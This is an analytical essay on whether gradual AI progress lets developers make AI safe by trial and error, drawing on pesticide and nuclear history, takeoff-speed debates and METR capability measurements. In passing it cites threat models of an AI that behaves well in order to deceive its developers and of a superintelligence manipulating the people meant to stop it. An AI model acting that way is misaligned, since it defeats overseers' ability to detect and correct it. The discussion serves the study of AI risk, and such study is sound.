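# Does gradual AI progress restore learning by trial and error? Continuity as the disputed premise in arguments that AI has no precedent

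## Learning from failure, and why some say AI breaks the pattern

People have made most dangerous technologies tolerably safe by trial and error. They try a design, see what goes wrong, change the design and try again. Many people expect this trial-and-error loop to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe too, because it worked for older technologies. Some who expect a catastrophe reply that AI is new in kind, so the record of older technologies is no guide to it. The dispute depends largely on whether that reply assumes that AI will improve by a sudden leap.

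### The loop at work

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five kinds of technological risk, gives a small example. Soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Others doubted it at first, but orchardists had reason to listen because they needed bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly did so.

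Morone and Woodhouse had expected chemicals to be a bad case for trial and error, since the harm could be grave and slow to appear. But they found that with pesticides, long delays had slowed learning without stopping it. By most standards, pesticides were less of a danger to American consumers in the 1980s than in the 1960s, though the harm along the way was substantial and some of it perhaps permanent. They also found that, despite decades of warnings, risky civilian technologies had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. But in India, a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed at least two thousand people.

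### Why the record reassures people about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because of how developers build these systems. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers let an algorithm adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can read off from the finished numbers how the system will behave. Developers therefore have to learn a lot by running a system and watching it, which makes trial and error more important for AI than for ordinary software.

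The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defends trial and error at length in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), gave a general reason for confidence in it. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, he and Adam Wildavsky contrast anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means preventing harm in advance, and it works only if someone knows what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to remedy it. Resilience means learning from harm and recovering from it, which takes far less foresight but requires a large stock of wealth, knowledge and organisation. AEI (2024), a think tank, has since cited *Searching for Safety* against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. AEI objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, a 2020 book by the policy analyst Adam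 Thierer, expresses the same confidence more broadly, calling humans "a remarkably resilient species" who find their way through major changes by constant experiment.

Even a pessimist can accept that AI already improves through trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that people are good at iterative design and that it works in most fields. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that it needs no special effort from safety researchers, because customers complain, engineers file bug reports and companies hire testers.

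Others are reassured by how many chances people would have to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects several versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer in the first place. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. He has since voiced concern about AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. The paper argues that intervention is more promising before superintelligence than after it, because a superintelligence could probably get resources without human help and manipulate the people meant to stop it.

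### The analogy and the reply

The reassurance is an argument by analogy. Earlier technologies were dangerous and unfamiliar at first, and people made them acceptably safe by correcting mistakes as they appeared. AI is also dangerous and unfamiliar, so people will probably make it acceptably safe in the same way. Critics usually accept this history but reply that trial and error worked for pesticides and cars because of some feature that AI lacks.

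A difference between AI and an earlier technology settles nothing until someone says which part of the trial-and-error loop it breaks. An exchange in Kraus contains two differences that still need that explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, point out that nuclear weapons do not copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

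There are three arguments that AI breaks the pattern of learning from failure. One is the no-fire-alarm argument, that no event will make it common knowledge that danger from AI is near and that acting on it is socially acceptable. Worried people would therefore wait for one another and take precautions late or not at all.

In the first-try argument, some AI system will one day be the first in a position where nobody could undo a failure of alignment. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must then work the first time, because there would be no second attempt.

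According to the pacing argument, law and safety practice adapt too slowly to keep up with AI. By the time regulators understand one generation of systems, companies are already selling a later one.

Defenders of trial and error have long made an exception for cases that must be handled correctly on the first try. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, held that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, but that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky and the pessimists can therefore agree on the principle and still disagree about whether AI falls under the exception.

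### Five conditions

The older literature on risky technologies has a good deal on when the loop works. For Morone and Woodhouse, the effects of errors must be "bearably mild" and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, approached the matter from the side of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reports, Collingridge held that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them and can change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that control takes legal, political and managerial capacity. Taken apart and put in order, these requirements come to five, and the orchardists met them all:

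1. Failures are survivable. The spray killed bees, and nobody lost the means to try again.
2. People notice the failures. Beekeepers lived by their hives and soon saw the losses.
3. Lessons carry over to the next system. What entomologists learned from a netted tree held for other orchards.
4. There is time for enough rounds. Trees blossom every year, so each spring brought another trial.
5. Someone is able and willing to make the correction. Orchardists chose when to spray, and their own crops gave them a reason to choose well.

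All five come in degrees. Morone and Woodhouse treat the severity of errors and the clarity of feedback as scales. A commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly objects that the essay treats the loop as either working or failing. The commenter argues that it can work better or worse, and that survival may depend on whether it works well enough.

Older technologies have often failed to meet these conditions. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was run under fear of a German bomb. Its managers therefore had no time to try ways of enriching uranium one after another, so they pursued several at once.

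In American nuclear power, engineers could often learn little about other reactors from a flaw in one, because utilities bought several generations of reactor from several makers, who partly customised each one for its site. The problem worsened as reactors grew. The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced two hundred megawatts, and by 1966 utilities were ordering reactors six times as powerful. Engineers could no longer promise that the containment building, until then the main defence, would hold if the core melted. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission had to shift its emphasis from containing accidents to preventing them.

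People can be unwilling to fix a fault even when it is plain. The US Department of Agriculture tried for a decade to teach fruit growers about arsenic residues, with little success. American shippers limited the arsenic on export fruit after Britain threatened an embargo in the mid-1920s, but residues on fruit sold at home stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

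Collingridge thought that as a technology ages, its harms tend to become easier to notice but harder to correct. In 1908 it was easy to change the design and use of the car, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time people knew of the harms, so much else depended on the car that change had become slow and expensive. This "dilemma of control", which Demos Helsinki, another think tank, also describes as a problem of pacing, can arise without a jump in the technology. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and put right at little cost. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. The objection is a good one, and it applies to Wildavsky's resilience too, because learning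 from failure reduces the need for foresight but still requires somebody to guess how large a failure to prepare for.

The remaining issue is survivability. A single large reactor accident could be a disaster, so nuclear regulators assumed that errors would happen and required designs that could withstand them, rather than relying on ordinary trial and error. The approach had limits. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) notes that engineers learned only through disasters such as Chernobyl in 1986 that safety devices around an inherently unsafe design are not enough, and it urges AI developers not to wait for a similar disaster.

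Gene splicing went better than nuclear power. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment, required containment for the others, and relaxed the rules as it gained test results and experience. From such cases, Morone and Woodhouse recommend that where a problem does not suit trial and error, people create conditions under which it does. The precedents are then more useful to optimists, because people can sometimes create a missing condition, but also less reassuring, because someone has to do so before the dangerous trials begin. Gene splicing was also easier to contain and test than nuclear power.

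### Taking the jump away

Some of the five conditions may fail for AI only if its capability jumps, while others may fail even if progress is gradual. Kraus suspects that the first-try argument depends on a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system which developers can safely test operates in a "different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus finds no clear reason in their book for such a sharp break, and suggests that they may be assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzee and human intelligence. Without a jump, he argues, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

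In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth treats fast takeoff as only one of several ways that trial and error can fail, and not among the most robust. Others include an AI system that behaves well in order to deceive, a fault that training has hidden from developers, and a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

Several papers make the same point about institutions. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), AI organisations may drift towards failure however capable their systems become, even while they complete every safety process. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls organisational errors that recur from one disaster to another "unlearned lessons". Both argue from past disasters, and so rely on precedent as much as the optimists do. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) raises a concern more specific to AI, that its use may wear down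 the ways of reporting, contesting and recovering from mistakes that keep safety-critical fields safe.

We can sort these arguments against the precedents by testing whether they depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. The test replaces any jump in an argument with continuous progress, where each system is only a little better than the last, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a premise then becomes false or much less likely, the argument depended on the jump, and evidence of smooth progress counts against it. If every premise still holds, optimists must answer the argument on other grounds. Some premises will become only slightly less likely. Speed needs separate treatment, because progress can be smooth and still too fast to leave time for enough rounds of trial and error.

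If utilities in the 1960s had increased the size of their reactors by a tenth at a time and run each size for years, engineers would have had many more chances to learn. But at some size, a melted core would still have become able to break through its containment, and nobody would have wanted to discover that size through an accident.

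## What "gradual" means, and whether AI progress has been gradual

People who call AI progress gradual can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Similarly, engineers who knew that each new reactor would be a tenth larger than the last would still not know how soon the next one was due or how dangerous it would be.

Continuity means that no system lands far above the earlier trend. Speed is how much calendar time passes between one level of ability and the next. Measurability is whether anyone can tell how capable a system is, ideally before its release. Whether progress counts as gradual also depends on the variable chosen, because test scores could rise smoothly while AI's effect on the economy, or its power to cause harm, jumps.

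These affect different conditions for trial and error. Continuity helps lessons carry over, since a system only slightly better than the last will probably fail in similar ways. Speed determines how many rounds of correction are possible in the time available, and measurability affects whether people notice a problem. Whether a failure is survivable depends on the system's power to cause harm, even if its test scores have risen smoothly. The remaining condition, that someone is able and willing to make the correction, depends more on people and institutions than on how AI improves.

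*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate that continuous change can still be fast. The mountain's face is continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but it is also very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Davidson's forecast contains no jump, but it leaves only about four years for trial and error between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that is significantly superhuman.

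### A test based on world output

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test of a gradual takeoff in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows just under 3% a year and takes about twenty-five years to double. Even in a slow takeoff by this definition, world output would grow far faster than it ever has.

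*A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* illustrates the test with a small model in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Counting human output as one unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, which raises the total from two to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total was about 1.01 units. Its rise to 2 over those four years is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output takes it past a full doubling, so AI output that triples every year just passes the test.

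The same arithmetic gives different results for other growth rates. The figures below hold human output constant.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before that |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| Threefold | 100% | 98% |
| Fourfold | 50% | 50% |
| Tenfold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

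AI output that grows fourfold or tenfold a year fails the test, even though its curve has no jumps. Christiano's test therefore mainly measures speed, in the economy rather than in the laboratory. It could also wrongly pass a sudden advance in AI, if the advance took so many years to spread through the economy that world output rose slowly.

The label "slow" can mislead, because Christiano thinks a slow takeoff means more progress early on. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the world of 2037 looks much like today's under a sudden takeoff, but under a slow one, systems somewhat short of superintelligence are already transforming the economy by then. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate between the two, Yudkowsky rejects this framing, arguing that nobody can hold the arrival date fixed. He would draw the slow curve starting slightly before the fast one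 peaks, and peaking later.

Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff might still produce powerful AI sooner than a sudden one, because early AI helps to build later AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The term "slow takeoff" therefore doesn't imply that there is plenty of time.

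### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures continuity more directly, by counting how many years of progress at the past rate arrived at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) gives an example. Suppose some measure of a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. It should now be at 610, but a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years were expected anyway, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

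AI Impacts applied this measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twelve of the trends had at least one jump of a century or more that stood out clearly from the earlier data. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Even so, Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she came to think large jumps were more common than she had believed, though not very common.

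Whether progress in explosives looked gradual depended heavily on the variable measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Of the two measures, only power by weight would have been much use for judging the danger to a target city.

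Whether progress looks gradual also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of Royal Navy warships had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that. Grace also notes that aeroplanes got faster year by year without affecting the transatlantic speed record, then beat it by a factor of four once they had the range to cross.

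Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. These are only two cases, and both trends measured narrow skills.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the arguments that AGI will be an exception. One is that developers could copy the first AGI onto a huge number of computers almost immediately. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software and rarely causes a jump, because each copy replaces a slightly worse program already running on the same machine. This reply is persuasive only if a slightly worse program exists, and AI Impacts concedes that easy copying can amplify a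 jump that has some other cause. It found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but still considers the question open.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's 2018 essay as he read it, and the two then argued directly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why their disagreement matters for trial and error. If takeoff is slow, developers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to become involved. A fast takeoff would require a solution to alignment in advance, without anyone having had the chance to practise.

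Christiano mainly argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually possible a little earlier, and is usually worth almost as much. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be one that is a bit less intelligent. That earlier AI should already be transforming the world, because companies compete to make money from whatever AI can do and will soon find any large, easy improvements.

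Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but denies that they need to have a comparable effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was nearly self-sustaining but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky and Christiano also discuss AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Yudkowsky says it added only a little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. He concludes that a system can contain 95% of the necessary technology but have less than a tenth of the effect.

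Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are similar in design, but only people have built spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could unlock those abilities. He argues that AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they would find such a change early. Yudkowsky replies that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human by adding relatively few genes. He takes this as proof that some small design changes bring many new abilities at once, and thinks AI developers might come across one.

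I think Christiano has the stronger argument here, because chimpanzees are poor evidence about a process that aims at usefulness. But his answer only makes a jump less likely and doesn't rule it out. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The world-output test will not settle the matter in time to be useful. Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to its trend until the end, partly because regulation keeps new technology out of use. He argues that AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design time is no longer what delays vaccines. He would therefore expect ordinary economic growth shortly before a catastrophe, and Christiano would expect it well before a slow takeoff, so economic data cannot distinguish their views until growth starts to climb.

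### Byrnes's case for a jump

In 2025 most alignment researchers expected large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to improve smoothly until they reached superintelligence. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that these models will never reach it. He expects superintelligence to come suddenly, from a different kind of AI that works more like the human brain.

Byrnes's evidence that such an AI is possible is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about a hundred million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit into a small genome. The same design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered. He thinks language models lack this core and that developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

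He expects that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks clearly relevant to AGI, it will need between zero and thirty person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a takeoff based on language models, estimated millions of person-years. He guesses that this stage would last two years at most and might happen within a single training run. Training might need little more than one gaming graphics card.

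Byrnes attributes the short distance to how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early but are then limited by what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. Most of the difficulty would be in reaching human understanding, and a system that had done so could surpass it with a little more training. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player and very little more to get it far beyond.

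If this is right, smooth progress in language models is almost irrelevant to whether trial and error will work. Companies might never release an intermediate version of the new AI, so nobody would learn from its mistakes. Byrnes also expects the new AI to be much more prone to deception than language models, so fewer lessons from them would carry over.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the simple core already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but gives some exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. Simple ideas can still stay hidden, as he argued, but the proof makes another of his predictions look weaker. He expected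 language models to remain aids to productivity, like a programmer's editing software, and never to become researchers in their own right.

That matters because his forecast depends on the order of events. He put AGI at probably five to twenty-five years away. If language models or their direct successors reach superintelligence before anyone discovers the simple core, the jump he describes will come too late to determine whether people could learn by trial and error. Language models' record since 2025 is therefore some evidence against his view of which kind of AI will get there first, but it cannot show that AI built on the simple core would develop smoothly.

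### Continuity in the record

The most discussed record of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced its central measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which that chance falls to 50%.

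A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

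In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026, when METR published a new version of its plot, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A forty-hour week is about twenty-two times as long as o3's horizon, or four and a half doublings. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime.

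These gains look continuous. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The trend has steepened, but without a visible jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It finds a similar change in an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests and began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

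A sharp change in the rate of progress is some reason for caution, though it is not itself a discontinuity. Grace saw such changes in fifteen historical trends, and in fourteen of them at least one change occurred at the same point as a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

A smooth trend also does not guarantee small steps between systems. If horizons grew tenfold a year, a company that released one model every twelve months would stay on trend while making each model's horizon ten times as long as the last. For trial and error, the size of that step matters more than its distance from the trend. By AI Impacts' measure, a model that arrived a year early, with a horizon ten times longer than expected, would count as a one-year jump, and the group's survey recorded only jumps of ten years or more. The measure is good for comparing AI with bridges and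 ships, but it could miss a leap in AI that developers would find very hard to handle.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a harder case. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

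Those two scores show rapid progress, but not what happened between them. Anthropic's table gives some indication, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The new model scored roughly double that, a big step for one release. Underlying ability may not have jumped, though, because steady improvement can push many projects past the pass mark at about the same time.

### Speed in the record

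The evidence on speed is clearer and less comforting. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months, or a little over tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, accounted for a large share of computing spending. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

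The doubling time is also one of the more reliable numbers in this field. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. METR had treated each human time as exact, although some came from only a few successful attempts and others were estimates for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

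Other evidence suggests a further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the change. Such a feedback loop could come to feel like a discontinuity, but AI Impacts observes that it would not strictly be one, because each step is only a little faster than the one before.

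Even without a jump in ability, the fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 roughly halves the time available for trial and error at each level of ability. A safety team that needs six months to find, understand and correct a fault used to see less than one doubling in that time. It now sees almost two, so the models in use when it finishes have horizons about three times as long as those in use when it started.

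### Measurability in the record

Measurement has become harder as the models have improved. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above sixteen hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. It has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the report that accompanied the new plot. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, while the models' horizons double in under four months.

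Individual models' horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary difference between people, would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors of that size are tolerable when judging whether AI progress is speeding up, but they are a serious problem when deciding whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

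The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person from two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could look like a leap on the plot if it fell within the easier range.

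Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability* and argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, like degrees Celsius. A higher score usually means a better model, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first few per cent of success might transform the world and the rest might matter much less. If Lewis is right, as I think he is, a smooth curve of scores is weak evidence of smooth progress in anything people care about. But his argument equally weakens the case for a hidden jump.

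The tests also favour work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

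Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models score about the same on its capability index, so a developer who relied on the index would have expected them to do about equally well at real work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six met the standard on any task.

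Outsiders also have limited access to the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

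All of these measures track how well AI does tasks that people set for it. Time horizons mainly cover software, Epoch's index covers tests, and the Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects. None measures how much damage a system could do if its goals were wrong, which would depend on its access to money, computers and people as well as its skill.

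## The argument that no clear warning will come

Measuring AI progress helps only if people act on the measurements. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that people would wait for a clear warning and that none would come. His no-fire-alarm argument depends on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### The smoke experiment

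Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire while smoke gradually filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors told to show no concern responded only 10% of the time. In another version, three ordinary students sat together, and five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, even once it was thick enough to make them cough.

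If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in about 98% of groups. Someone responded in only three groups in eight, so being in a group made the students much less likely to act. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while watching the others, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

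In his view, a fire alarm ends this standoff even though it adds little evidence of a fire. He could not remember an alarm that had signaled a real fire, and smoke under a door is better evidence. But everybody in the building hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody loses face by walking out.

He thinks that many people who call themselves too uncertain to act on AI are really afraid of looking foolish. As a test, he suggests they imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

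### Why no milestone would settle the matter

Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside such projects do worse. Four years after the Wrights flew, some respected intellectuals still thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

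Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and that it always feels hard because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. At one conference, where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, performance on Winograd schemas improved unexpectedly, though it fell short of 80%.

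Achievements are just as hard to interpret, because people misjudge how much intelligence a task requires. The impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion mainly showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence, and it revealed only a little about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general. But he could not say whether it meant that AGI was ten years away, and anyone could reply that Go, too, had been easier than people thought. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, all of them open to dispute.

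He also doubted that a clearer warning would lead people to act better. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution that is failing badly now will probably fail again after the next warning. His example is a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text. That country will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million passwords, because a country competent enough to fix it would not have set up such a system.

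Yudkowsky's point is too strong as a general law, since American pesticide regulation did improve. But the improvement took decades, so the example supports a weaker version, that institutions seldom become competent as soon as a warning arrives.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputes his claim that fire alarms work by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. She points to a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, and the person sitting with actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once someone in a safety vest told them to go. If alarms worked as Yudkowsky claims, these people should have left at once.

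Grace thinks that fire alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement, much as someone worried about AI can point to an impressive model. In a university hall, they also invoke the authority of the dean, who wrote the evacuation rule calmly, long before any fire, and without risking embarrassment. These effects come in degrees, and none depends on everybody agreeing at a single moment.

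She also describes how groups usually respond to danger without an alarm. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. A second person agrees, a third gets up to look, and the group becomes more or less concerned depending on what that person finds. Once one person leaves, it is easier for the next to follow. On this account, embarrassment slows the group's response but doesn't stop it.

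Her historical cases fit that pattern. A few scientists were worrying about the ozone layer before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about gene splicing started with a handful of people and grew despite opposition from other scientists. The bombing of Hiroshima was perhaps the closest thing to a universal alarm, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

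Grace doubts that the smoke experiment measures fear of embarrassment alone. Students who stayed in the room said they hadn't thought there was a fire. Most took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a truth gas. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who overheard someone having an apparent seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though the others couldn't see them react.

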